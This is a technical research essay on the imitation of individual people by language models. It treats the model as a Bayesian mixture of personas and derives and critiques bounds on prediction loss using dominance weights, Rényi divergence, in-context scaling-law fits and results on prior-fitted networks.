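| Questions asked | Synthetic users, adaptive | Real users, adaptive | Real users, fixed | Real users, best psychometric test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.089 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.044 |
| 20 | 1.043 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.015 |
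| 50 | 1.011 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1.011 |
| 86 | 1.006 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

Every extra batch of questions improves the predictions for synthetic users, but for real users the fixed method predicts best after about 20 questions and then gets worse. An exact Bayesian with the right prior would never expect to predict worse after learning more, so the decline suggests that the real users are missing from the dictionary. As answers accumulate, weight moves to the personas that best fit all the answers, and those personas may predict the five targets poorly.

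Wang, Wu and Zeevi suggest that the adaptive method loses its early lead because it chooses the questions that would be most informative if its current estimates were right, so it can settle too soon on the wrong group of personas. A varied, fixed set of questions protects against this. The same may apply when collecting demonstrations from a person whom the mixture might not contain.

The personas' own uncertainty was essential. In one variant, each persona put about 90% of its probability on a single answer and spread the rest over the others. After 86 questions, the loss on real users was 1.472, worse than uniform guessing. A confident persona has a very large divergence from anyone who differs from it, and the exact updates can put nearly all the weight on one such persona after a few answers.

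Merging the 2,058 personas into 50 average types barely changed the final loss, which was 0.977 compared with 0.979 in the same sample of users. The method seems to predict a new user from a broad type, as the trade-off between weight and accuracy would suggest for a short questionnaire. After all 86 questions, it beats the best psychometric test by only 0.007 nats per question. Its practical advantage is that it can handle a new question immediately, whereas the psychometric tests can't until many people have answered it.

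Wang, Wu and Zeevi warn that a dictionary with too few members of some group will systematically assign low probability to that group's members. Adding more real people to the dictionary would not entirely solve the problem, because each entry is GPT-5-mini's estimate of how someone would answer. Even a person whose data went into the dictionary may not closely match their own entry.

### From answers and style to actions

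The bound concerns the demonstrator's full distribution μ, and a model can predict a person's answers to separate survey questions with high accuracy and still diverge greatly from μ. For example, suppose two predictors both pick a person's answer to yes-or-no questions 75% of the time. The average log loss is 0.56 nats per question for a predictor that always gives its choice a probability of 0.75, and 1.73 nats for one that always gives its choice 0.999.

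Scoring answers separately also misses correlations between them. Suppose someone is equally likely to support both of two related policies or oppose both. A predictor that treats the answers as independent and gives each a probability of one half has the right probability for each answer, but it loses ln 2 nats on the pair. Simulations tend to make answers too correlated instead, which is one of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured.

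μ also includes what a person doesn't know. Kang and colleagues report that language models have difficulty leaving out knowledge that a particular person lacks, and usually make typical human mistakes less often than people do. If a demonstrator gets a certain kind of question wrong 30% of the time and the nearest persona only 5%, the persona's excess loss is about 0.32 nats per question, or 32 nats over a hundred questions, however well the persona matches the demonstrator's opinions and prose.

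The largest gap may be between what people write and what they do. Kang and colleagues note that training text contains no direct record of people's actions, only their accounts of what they did or intend to do. Because people often don't do what they intend, the researchers recommend asking a simulated person what they have just done instead of what they will do. Kang and colleagues also report that base models prompted with life stories reproduced people's favouritism towards their own political party in published studies of money-sharing games. This result is about groups, and many different sets of individuals could produce the same average.

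The evidence for individuals is less encouraging. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of economic choices with real money at stake. The simulated players were also too rational, and fine-tuning did not correct this. A persona could predict every word somebody writes about honesty and still be wrong about whether they would return a lost wallet. A bound estimated from the person's writing would cover that decision only if the mixture also predicted the action and some component with a reasonable weight came close to what the person does.

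## Defining and estimating one person's weight from demonstrations

To compute a bound for a particular person, we need a definition of their weight that we can check against a network's probabilities. Universal coding, the branch of information theory that studies how to compress data without knowing which source produced them, offers a definition that doesn't require the network to contain personas. A good code compresses a sequence with probability q(x) to about −log₂ q(x) bits, so a predictor's total log loss in bits is about the length of the compressed file.

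*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls a code universal, relative to a set of candidate sources, if it compresses every sequence almost as well as the candidate that fits that sequence best. The extra length is the code's regret. A Bayesian mixture is universal because it uses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a candidate with weight w, a property called dominance. But the tutorial defines regret for any probability distribution, not only for mixtures.

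Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the simple case of a program that predicts yes-or-no answers by counting. After m answers, m₁ of them yes, it gives yes a probability of (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). The program stores two numbers and has no list of sources, but its predictions exactly match those of a Bayesian mixture over all possible coin biases, under a prior that favours biases near 0 and 1. For other families of sources, the match is only approximate. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* shows that when the true source lies outside the family, a predictor that keeps re-estimating the best-fitting source can have a larger or smaller overhead than the mixture.

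Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) is another universal distribution, defined without a prior. It takes the probability that the best-fitting candidate gives to each sequence, then divides by the sum of these probabilities over all sequences. For coins and 100 tosses, we calculate that the sum is about 13, so NML gives every sequence at least about 1/13 of the probability that any coin gives it. No prior could give a weight of 1/13 to each of the infinitely many possible biases. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) proves that NML, where it exists, is the only predictor with the smallest possible worst-case regret, so no other predictor guarantees every coin as large a weight.

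### The largest weight that the predictions allow

Let q be a network's distribution and μ the demonstrator's. We define the person's dominance weight wₙ as the largest number for which

q(x) ≥ wₙ μ(x), for every sequence x of n symbols

Equivalently, wₙ is the smallest value of q(x)/μ(x) over all sequences the demonstrator could produce. It depends only on q and μ, so it is well defined even though there are many ways to split q into components.

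A short derivation connects it to those splits. For any w below one, define

ν(x) = [ q(x) − w μ(x) ] / (1 − w)

The values of ν sum to one, and none is negative if w is at most wₙ. In that case ν is a probability distribution, and q is a mixture that gives weight w to μ and the rest to ν. If w is larger than wₙ, some value of ν is negative and no such mixture exists. The dominance weight wₙ is therefore the largest weight the person can have in any mixture that equals the network's distribution over n symbols.

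In the earlier example of two yes-or-no answers, the coin-tosser has a dominance weight of 1. Someone who tosses a coin once and gives that answer both times has a weight of 1/2, and someone who always says yes has a weight of 1/4. These weights add up to more than 1 because each is the person's share in whichever split favours them most, so a large weight for one person doesn't leave less for everybody else.

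Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, study a family of measures of difference between distributions, indexed by a number called the order. At order one, the measure is the KL divergence. At order infinity, it is the logarithm of the largest value of μ(x)/q(x), which in our notation is ln(1/wₙ). They prove that the measure never falls as the order rises, so

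D(μ‖q) ≤ ln(1/wₙ)

This is the dominance bound for n steps, without any assumption that q is a mixture.

It also follows from their results that ln(1/wₙ) can't fall as n grows, so the weight can shrink but never grow. In the equal mixture of the coin-tosser and the persona who always says yes, the second persona's dominance weight is 3/4 for one answer, 5/8 for two and 9/16 for three, approaching the prior weight of 1/2. In the counting program, the same persona's weight is 0.056 for 100 answers and 0.0056 for 10,000, approaching zero. The bound rises from 2.9 to 5.2 nats, which is still small, but no single bound holds for every length. Unless we know that a network is an exact mixture, we have to give a length with any claim about someone's weight.

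### The likelihood ratio in a true mixture

If the predictor is an exact mixture ξ, the likelihood of the demonstrations tells us much more. Rearranging the earlier formula for the posterior weight gives

ξ(h) / μ(h) = w / w(h)

The left side is the probability of the demonstrations h under the mixture divided by their probability under the demonstrator. The posterior weight w(h) can't exceed one, so this ratio is never below w. As the demonstrations identify the person more clearly, w(h) approaches one and the ratio approaches w from above.

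With the same equal mixture, three yeses from the persona who always says yes give a ratio of 9/16. The posterior weight is then 8/9, and multiplying the two recovers the prior weight, 9/16 × 8/9 = 1/2. After ten yeses, the ratio is 0.5005. For a real person the ratio would be so small that it is easier to use its logarithm. For example, an excess loss of 200 bits means a ratio of 2⁻²⁰⁰.

The ratio levels off above w if the demonstrations can't distinguish the person from others. Suppose 999 other personas, each with the same prior weight as the demonstrator, would have answered every question so far exactly as the demonstrator did. Then the demonstrator's posterior weight can't rise above 1/1,000, and the ratio levels off at 1,000w. Using 1,000w as the person's own weight would make the bound about ten bits too small, and the error would be detectable only when a new question drew different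 answers from the group.

### Why demonstrations give only an upper limit

For a network that may not be a mixture, wₙ is the smallest ratio over every sequence that the person could produce, while a transcript gives the ratio for one of them. We therefore know only that

wₙ ≤ q(h) / μ(h)

A large excess loss can show that a weight is small, as in Ozelim and Zenil's test on hidden programs, but a small excess loss doesn't show that the weight is large, because the network may do far worse on a transcript that nobody has collected. Even twenty yes-or-no answers allow more than a million different transcripts, and the demonstrator supplies only one of them. A guarantee needs a lower limit on the weight, and more demonstrations can only reduce the upper limit.

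One could settle for a guarantee about most transcripts, but it would not bound the average excess loss. By our calculation, if 300 independent transcripts all have an excess loss below 200 bits, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of such transcripts do. The remaining 1% could still dominate the average, since an excess loss of 100,000 bits on each would add 1,000 bits to it. The sampled transcripts would also have to be as long as the conversations in which the imitator will be used.

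There is a more basic obstacle: nobody knows μ(h). Running the network over the transcript once gives q(h) exactly, but the person's own probability for what they wrote has to come from some stand-in distribution r. We can show that any stand-in biases the result in the same direction. Averaged over the person's sequences,

E_μ[ ln r(x) − ln q(x) ] = D(μ‖q) − D(μ‖r) ≤ ln(1/wₙ)

The left side is the excess loss that we would measure using r, and it falls short of the true value by D(μ‖r), which is never negative. An imperfect stand-in therefore makes the person look more predictable to the network than they are, which makes the weight look larger. The resulting bound is too small, so the error is in the unsafe direction. (The argument requires that r was fixed before anyone saw the text used for scoring.)

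### Subtracting the settled rate

The most direct estimator uses the network after a long context as the stand-in. This assumes that the network eventually learns the person, so that its later log loss per token is unavoidable. The excess loss is the total loss above that rate while the network was learning, and it approaches log₂(1/w) by the identity for mixtures.

Suppose a network reads 10,000 tokens of one person's writing and has a total log loss of 41,000 bits. On further text by the same person, its loss settles at 4.08 bits per token. At that rate, the total loss on 10,000 tokens would be 40,800 bits. The 200-bit difference gives an estimated weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰.

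The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the settled rate:

| Settled rate (bits per token) | Loss at that rate (bits) | Bits left over | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.06 | 40,600 | 400 | 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| 4.07 | 40,700 | 300 | 2⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 4.08 | 40,800 | 200 | 2⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 4.09 | 40,900 | 100 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 4.10 | 41,000 | 0 | 1 |

An error of 0.01 bits per token changes the estimate by 100 bits. In the last row, an error of half a percent in the rate makes the person appear to make up the whole mixture.

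Researchers use the same subtraction to measure what a network learns in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area between the loss curve and its final level, and interprets it as the description length of the trained model. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), Donoway, Joren and colleagues apply the subtraction to fine-tuning, where the parameters change instead of the context. They add up the log loss on each training example before the network learns from it, then subtract the loss the trained network would have on the same number of new examples.

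Donoway and colleagues compare this quantity with an older one, surplus description length, which subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could achieve. Their version is never larger, and the two are equal only if training reaches the optimum. They prefer their version because the lowest achievable loss is usually unknown. For estimating a person's weight, however, the difference is the unsafe error. If the person's true rate is 4.06 bits per token and the network never gets below 4.08, the excess loss over the transcript is 400 bits, but the estimator reports 200. The estimate also omits the 200 bits that the network loses over every further 10,000 tokens.

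A second problem is that the total log loss varies by chance from one sample of the person's writing to the next. If the log loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 4 bits and varies independently, we calculate that the total for 10,000 tokens would vary by about 400 bits, twice the quantity we want to estimate. Measuring the settled rate to within 0.01 bits per token would take about 160,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

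A paired comparison would remove much of this noise. We could set aside some of the person's answers and measure the network's loss on them after zero, ten, a hundred, and more demonstrations. Subtracting the loss on the same answers after the longest context cancels most of the variation in how hard the answers are to predict. The excess loss is then the sum of these differences over all the positions in the transcript. This works only if the demonstrations are separate answers of a similar kind, and it doesn't correct for a network that never fully learns the person.

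Well-chosen questions would also help. Donoway and colleagues note that a single yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies. If only personas with a combined 1/1,024 of the weight would say yes, a yes gives the mixture a loss of ten bits and rules out everyone else. If revealing questions identified the person within 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000, an error of 0.01 bits per token would move the estimate by 10 bits instead of 100. We can select the questions without biasing the estimate because the theory allows us to condition on them, but we can't select the answers.

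### Topic and format

The loss can fall even if the network isn't learning who the person is. Fifty answers pasted one after another share a layout, a typical length and perhaps a subject, and the network learns these too. Donoway and colleagues show with a simple model that learning a format can make the loss fall quickly early on, before the network has learned much of the task itself. They recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

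For a person, the loss on answer tokens still includes the effects of topic and length. We could measure those effects with a control transcript that has the same format and subjects but a different author for each answer. There is no single person to learn from the control, so its excess loss comes from everything else. Donoway and colleagues use random labels as a similar baseline, for which their measure should be zero. If the excess loss were 60 bits on the control and 200 on the demonstrator's transcript, about 140 bits would be due to the person. The weight relevant to an imitator that always works in this format would then be nearer 2⁻¹⁴⁰ than 2⁻²⁰⁰.

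But subtracting too much is dangerous because it makes the estimated weight too high. Age, profession and region can affect how people write about a subject. If the control authors share the demonstrator's background, the subtraction leaves out part of the work of finding the right type of person, which the imitator will still have to do unless its prompt supplies that background.

A change of topic can ruin the estimate. Suppose the 10,000 tokens are about wiring a house, while the text used for the settled rate is about a family holiday and is harder to predict by 0.1 bits per token. The estimator then subtracts 1,000 bits too many and gives −800 bits. That would mean a weight far above one, which is impossible, so the mistake is easy to notice. With a difference of 0.01 bits per token, the result is 100 bits, which is also wrong but looks plausible. Real differences between kinds of text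 are much larger. Kang's base models had about twice the loss per token on Reddit replies as on messages to chatbots.

### Fitting a curve to in-context learning

One can also estimate the prior weight by fitting a formula to how predictions improve with more examples, instead of measuring the whole excess loss. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived such a formula from Bayes' rule in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They assume that a model has a list of sources with prior weights ρ, and that every example in the prompt is identical. After n examples, a source that gives the example a probability P has a posterior weight proportional to ρPⁿ. The probability of the next example is the average of the sources' predictions under these weights.

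For one right source and one set of alternatives, their practical version is

p(next example) = [ ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1) ] / [ ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn) ]

Here ρ₊ is the prior weight of the right source, P₊ is the probability that source gives to its own examples, and ρ₋ and P₋ are the corresponding numbers for the alternatives. The efficiency coefficient K lets an example count as more or less than one Bayesian update. Arora and colleagues added it because examples can contain several tokens and differ in how informative they are.

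Suppose the right source has a prior weight of 1% and gives each of its examples a probability of 0.8, while the alternatives give each 0.4. With K = 1, each example doubles the odds in favour of the right source. The predicted probability is 40% without examples, 63% after seven and almost 80% after fourteen. A source with a smaller prior weight would produce a curve of the same shape further to the right.

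Arora and colleagues tested the formula on GINC, an artificial dataset from Xie and colleagues in which five hidden Markov models have equal prior weights. They trained networks with 1 to 16 layers, and those with at least three layers learned from examples. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly matched the true uniform priors, and the match was closer when each example was longer. K also tended to rise with example length, as expected if longer examples carry more evidence.

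They compared the formula with three curves that have no Bayesian interpretation. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the average actual probability. To test extrapolation, they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The real models were seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with one billion to 405 billion parameters, evaluated on reasoning, personality and safety tests.

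| Curve | GINC, fitted to all points | GINC, extrapolated | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |

The extrapolation result is the best evidence for the Bayesian formula, because even a wrong formula can fit the data used to set its parameters. But the result depends on how the formula handles the probabilities that each source gives to the other sources' examples, which the data don't reveal directly. The version in the table sets some of these probabilities equal to one another. Setting different ones equal gave an extrapolation error of 0.0603, only slightly better than the power law. With no such restriction, the formula fitted the full GINC curves about as well as the logistic curve did, but its extrapolation error was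 0.1820, the worst of all, evidently because quite different sets of priors can fit the same points.

On the real models, the Bayesian formula had a slightly higher average error than the logistic curve, and the difference was statistically significant. The formula's small advantages over the other two curves were not significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that language models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. They don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners, since non-Bayesian curves fit equally well.

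Recovering five equal weights of 1/5 is also a much easier test than recovering a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. For such a person, the start of the curve would look the same as if the weight were zero. The only information about the weight would be how many examples it takes before the person's component catches up with the alternatives. From the formula, we can derive that this happens after

n = log(ρ₋/ρ₊) / [ K log(P₊/P₋) ]

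In the example above, n is 6.6. Doubling K and squaring the prior odds, from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9,801, leaves n unchanged. The two cases differ in how steeply the curve rises, so the estimate of the prior depends on measuring that steepness accurately. If K is wrong by 20%, an estimate of 200 bits is wrong by about 40 bits.

The efficiency coefficient also makes the meaning of the fitted prior less clear. In an exact mixture, each example changes a source's weight by its likelihood ratio, with no adjustment. If K is 0.5 even when P₊ and P₋ are correct for whole examples, the network uses only half the evidence. A component with the fitted prior weight would then not give a dominance bound, because the network would need twice as many examples as the mixture to find it. The assumption of identical examples also fits a person badly, since their next answer normally differs from the last one.

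### Instruction tuning and the fitted priors

Arora and colleagues also used the formula to test whether further training changes the weights of the sources or what the network has learned about each source. When they trained the GINC networks further on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models, the fitted prior for that model stayed low at first and then rose abruptly. Larger networks needed more training before the rise. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts had a broader effect, lowering the probabilities that the sources, including the preferred one, gave to their own examples.

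Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the fitted priors of the behaviours it was meant to discourage, but the model could still learn those behaviours from examples in its context. Their fitted posterior weights eventually approached one in both versions. The researchers take this as further evidence that instruction tuning mostly changes the weight on each behaviour and leaves the model's knowledge of it in place.

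If the same is true of personas, an assistant model is a worse prior over people only by a fixed amount. Reducing a person's weight from 2⁻²⁰⁰ to 2⁻²²⁰ adds 20 bits to the bound on the imitator's total loss, however many tokens it predicts. A change in the persona's own predictions would add loss on every token. The gap between Kang's base and assistant versions of Mistral comes from short exchanges, so either change could explain it. Measuring the gap after thousands of tokens by one author would help distinguish the two, because the gap should vanish if only the personas' weights have changed. The GINC results with preference training suggest that the gap might remain.

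### Comparing candidate authors

Likelihood ratios are a standard way to decide between two possible authors of a text. If author A's distribution predicts the text 30 bits better than author B's, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of about a billion. This factor doesn't depend on the prior odds, so it can't be used to estimate them. Choi and Li's method of choosing examples for a persona doesn't need the prior odds.

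We could instead compare a candidate author's distribution with the network as a whole, using a copy of the network fine-tuned on the person's writing as the stand-in r. If the copy predicts a new text by that person 150 bits better than the original network does, the copy's own dominance weight is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The person's weight may be even smaller, because the copy imitates them imperfectly. Scoring the copy on its training text could instead make the weight look too small, because the copy may have memorised whole sentences, which would inflate the excess loss.

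We can read the weight of one kind of component exactly from the network. Van Erven and Harremoës note that if we condition a distribution on an event, the result's divergence from the original is minus the logarithm of the event's probability, at every order. Suppose the event is that a document opens with a particular byline. If the network gives the byline a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, then the network's own distribution over documents with that byline has a dominance weight of exactly 2⁻⁴⁰.

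This is both a lower and an upper limit, which no set of demonstrations can provide. But it applies to the network's version of the author. A network gives some probability to the name of the electrician who has never posted online, then continues with text that almost anyone could have written. To get a bound for the real man, we would have to add the divergence between his distribution and the network's distribution after his name, which is again unknown. The weight also applies only to documents that begin with the byline, so it doesn't measure how well the network would predict his unsigned messages.

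### Counting samples

The last estimator needs no demonstrations. If a network is a mixture, a text generated from an empty input comes from each persona with a probability equal to its prior weight. One could therefore generate many texts and estimate the person's weight as the share that are by that person. Predictive Monte Carlo, which recovers the priors of small transformers, relies on the same idea. Baker and colleagues used it with 5,000 generated sequences of 2,000 symbols each, and the result was close to the known prior.

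Counting is practical only when the weight is large. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, it takes about a million samples on average to find one text by the person, and about 100 million to estimate the weight to within 10%. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, finding one text takes about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ samples on average, which would take a computer generating a billion samples per second about 5 × 10⁴³ years.

We would also have to recognise the person's texts among the rest. If a classifier wrongly accepts one text in a million, then at a weight of 2⁻²⁰ about half the texts it accepts are by other people, and at 2⁻²⁰⁰ practically all of them are. If we found no matches in 5,000 samples, we could say with 95% confidence only that the weight is below about 0.0006, which is another upper limit.

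## What is left of the bound when the network only approximates a mixture

Demonstrations give only an upper limit on a person's weight, but whoever assembles the training data can know the weight itself. With about a million equally likely personas, each has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in the mixture ξ that generates the data, which gives a dominance bound of 13.9 nats. But the imitator predicts with a trained network q, which only approximates ξ.

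Let ε be the KL divergence from ξ to q over the length of a sequence, D(ξ‖q). By the loss identity for prior-fitted networks, ε is how much the network's expected loss on new training sequences exceeds the lowest possible loss. Even when ε is only one nat, the network's bound for a rare persona can be more than a million nats higher than the ideal mixture's.

### Splitting the excess loss in two

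We can derive the increase as follows. For a person μ with weight w in ξ, the network's expected excess loss is

D(μ‖q) = D(μ‖ξ) + E_μ[ ln(ξ(x)/q(x)) ] ≤ ln(1/w) + E_μ[ ln(ξ(x)/q(x)) ]

The first part is the dominance bound. The second part is a log ratio that measures how much worse the network predicts this person's text than the exact mixture would. Training controls only the average of this log ratio over sequences from the whole mixture, which is ε.

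Dominance connects the two averages. Since μ(x) is at most ξ(x)/w, the average of any non-negative quantity over the person's sequences is at most 1/w times its average over the mixture's. The log ratio can be negative, so we first replace its negative values with zero. This raises its average over the mixture by at most the total variation distance between ξ and q, which is at most √(ε/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Hence

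E_μ[ ln(ξ(x)/q(x)) ] ≤ (ε + √(ε/2)) / w

For w = 2⁻²⁰ and ε = 1 nat, the right side is 1.71 × 1,048,576, so the bound rises from 13.9 nats to about 1.8 million.

A finer argument gives a limit of 1 + ε/w, or about 1.05 million nats. If f is the log ratio, then f − 1 + e⁻ᶠ is never negative and averages at most ε over the mixture, so it averages at most ε/w over the person's sequences. Because e⁻ᶠ is positive, f averages at most 1 + ε/w over those sequences.

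This limit is almost exact in the worst case. Suppose the person's texts are unlike anyone else's, and a network copies ξ except that it gives each of those texts e⁻ᶜ times the right probability. The network's ε is then about w(c − 1). With ε = 1, c can be as large as 1.05 million. Over a million tokens, that is an error of about one nat per token.

If w is off by a factor of a thousand, the dominance bound changes by only 6.9 nats, but the limit on the new term can be multiplied by a thousand. To keep that term below 13.9 nats for this person, ε must be below about 0.000012 nats over the whole sequence.

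### Why training hardly corrects errors about rare people

The training loss counts each person in proportion to their weight, so the network can be wrong about rare people with little effect on the loss. Suppose the network predicts one person worse than the exact mixture does by 0.1 nats per token. Over 10,000 tokens this adds 1,000 nats to that person's loss, about seventy times the original bound. If the person's weight is 2⁻²⁰, it adds only about 0.001 nats to the average training loss on a sequence of that length. A network with limited capacity will reduce its training loss more by using that capacity to predict more common kinds of writer.

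A small ε is much more reassuring for a person drawn at random from the prior. Since ξ is the weighted average of the personas, the weighted average of their second parts is exactly ε. With ε = 1, the second part is at most 101 nats for personas who together hold at least 99% of the weight. But an imitator's demonstrator is a particular person, not a random draw from the prior, and may be in the remaining 1%. That 1% can include more than 10,000 people with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ each, or 80 million people if the prior is spread evenly over eight billion.

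### How published results avoid the factor

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a bound with the same two parts. They assume that a hidden concept generates each sequence and measure regret, the average excess log loss per response compared with the best concept in hindsight. If the true concept is also the best in hindsight, a perfectly trained model's regret after t examples is at most ln(1/w)/t, which is the dominance bound divided by the number of examples.

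For an imperfect model, they first bound the average total variation distance between the network's predictions and the ideal ones over the pretraining data. Let Δ be their limit on this error. Up to a constant factor, the regret after T examples is then at most

β/T + κ b Δ

where β is an upper limit on ln(1/w), b limits how far the two log probabilities of a single token can differ, and κ is the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in use and its probability in pretraining. To limit b, they assume that every token has at least some fixed probability under every concept.

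Zhang and colleagues treat κ as a constant. In our reading, κ contains the missing factor of 1/w. If one person writes all the demonstrations h, the ratio for that prompt is μ(h)/ξ(h), which equals w(h)/w by the formula for the posterior weight. As the demonstrations identify the person more clearly, w(h) approaches one and the ratio approaches 1/w, so κ is large for the prompts that work best.

More pretraining data reduces Δ, but slowly. If a transformer can represent the ideal predictions exactly, Δ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pretraining tokens. Offsetting a κ of 2²⁰ would therefore take about 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) times as much data. The second term is also an average per response, so the corresponding limit on total loss grows in proportion to T.

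Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, avoid the factor by averaging over tasks. They study regression, where the network predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. The error splits exactly into a Bayes gap (the network's mean squared difference from the exact Bayesian prediction) and a posterior variance that no predictor can remove. For a simplified transformer, they prove that the Bayes gap shrinks with the number and length of the training prompts. The test tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks, so rare tasks contribute little to the average here too. We can conclude only that the gap on a task type with weight α is at most 1/α times the average gap.

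Another of their theorems does concern a single type of task. It includes an error term proportional to (1 − α)/α because the predictor doesn't yet know the type, but this term shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If each example favours the right type by one nat on average, 28 examples are enough to cancel a factor of a million. But the theorem describes the exact Bayesian predictor, so it doesn't apply to a trained network's errors on that type. Their result on changed conditions allows new inputs but keeps the distribution of tasks fixed, so it doesn't cover a switch from the whole population to one person.

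In experiments with a GPT-2 architecture, Wakayama and Suzuki found that the network closely tracked the exact predictor and, after only a few examples, came close to a predictor that knew the type in advance. The mixtures had two or three families of functions, far too few to show how a network handles one component in a million.

### Bias from the training prior

Even a network that reproduced its posterior predictive perfectly could be wrong because of unintended assumptions in its training prior. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, found such an assumption in networks that estimate the average effect of a treatment, such as the effect of radiotherapy on tumour size. If sicker patients receive the treatment more often, the difference between treated and untreated patients is a misleading estimate of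 the effect, a problem called confounding.

One study drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the priors behind several prior-fitted networks, including TabPFN, and found that the confounding in them was concentrated around zero. One explanation is that, in randomly drawn models, the features that determine treatment are rarely the ones that determine the outcome. A network trained on such data has a prior that strongly favors little or no confounding, and the bias can fade very slowly as real data accumulate, or not at all.

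In our derivation, this bias belongs to the first part of the bound, because the prior gives too little weight to strongly confounded sources. A persona sampler could have the same fault. If it drew profession, politics and writing style independently, combinations that are common among real people might be very rare in the prior.

Melnychuk and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting each posterior sample with a term computed from the prediction errors on the real data. The correction works in theory if the estimates of outcomes and treatment probabilities converge fast enough. In a synthetic test of that condition, the remaining error generally fell as the training data grew. It rose beyond about 5,000 rows, apparently because TabPFN estimated extreme treatment probabilities poorly. The method also corrects only one number, an average effect, while an imitator needs a distribution over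 everything a person might say.

A second bias comes from the questions. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that a prior-fitted network can treat a new input as evidence about which task it faces, before it sees the answer. They call a prior separable if the inputs carry no information about the task. When they trained a network on a non-separable prior simple enough for exact calculation, its predictions matched the Bayesian answer that uses the new input as evidence.

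For an imitator, the inputs are the questions put to the demonstrator. In ordinary text, questions about fuse boxes tend to appear near answers by electricians, so a language model's prior is unlikely to be separable. The bound for answers alone assumed that the questions don't change the personas' weights. Without that assumption, we can derive

excess loss on answers ≤ ln(1/w) + ln ξ(questions) − ln μ(questions)

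where each probability is the product of the predictions for the successive questions, given everything before them, and μ stands for the person's component in the mixture. Suppose a designer asks an electrician fifty questions from a philosophy exam, and the mixture predicts those questions 40 nats better than the electrician's component does. The bound on the answers then rises from 13.9 to 53.9 nats, although the electrician answers exactly as the component would.

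More demonstrations eventually remove this effect if the mixture contains the right source and the data identify it. If the source is missing, Kobialka and colleagues prove that the weight can settle on a component that fits the inputs well but predicts the answers arbitrarily badly, even when the prior contains a component that predicts them better. The resulting error adds to the error the missing-person bound already allows.

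### Assuming a bounded ratio

If ξ(x)/q(x) never exceeds a number B, the second part of the bound is at most ln B. Even B = 1,000 would add only about 6.9 nats. But low average loss doesn't guarantee that the ratio has any such limit. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability of a rare event from its frequency in the training sample. If the event never occurs in the sample, the model gives it a probability of zero, and the ratio for that event is infinite.

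Chen and colleagues study a weaker condition that limits how often the ratio reaches a given size N. When x is drawn from the mixture, the ratio reaches N with probability at most ε/(ln N − 1). For ε = 1 and N equal to a million, this limit is 7.8%. Every text by a person with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ could fall within that 7.8%. They describe a milder case of the same problem, in which correct answers make up 10% of the data and the failure rate on them can be ten times the rate on the data as a whole. For our demonstrator, with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the failure rate can be about a million times the overall rate.

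Their main theorem gives a better limit for networks that maximise the likelihood of the training data. The failure rate falls as the number of training sequences grows, and it need not increase with their length. In a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the failure rate did not. But the failure rate could rise during training while the KL divergence was still falling, so a lower loss doesn't always mean fewer extreme errors.

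Even this theorem leaves a failure rate of at least about one divided by the number of training texts. To guarantee failures on no more than 1% of our demonstrator's texts, the designer would need at least 100 million training texts, about 100 of them by the demonstrator. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the network's parameters matches the data distribution exactly.

For an artificial mixture of listed personas, the designer can check the ratio ξ/q directly, because a computer can evaluate the sum ξ(x). Averaging ln(ξ/q) over texts sampled from one persona estimates the second part for that persona, however small its weight. Nobody can sample from a real person in this way or compute ξ for the text of the web.

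### Measuring loss on the person's held-out behaviour

The designer can instead set aside some of the person's writing and measure the network's log loss on it. This requires neither ξ nor w, and it can reveal errors that don't show up in the training loss. The expected loss is D(μ‖q) plus the entropy of the person's writing, so it is an upper bound on D(μ‖q).

At 4.08 bits per token, the limit for 10,000 tokens is about 28,300 nats. That is far below 1.8 million, but most of it may reflect how unpredictable the writer is. The measurement is much more useful for behaviour with little unavoidable loss, such as strongly habitual choices.

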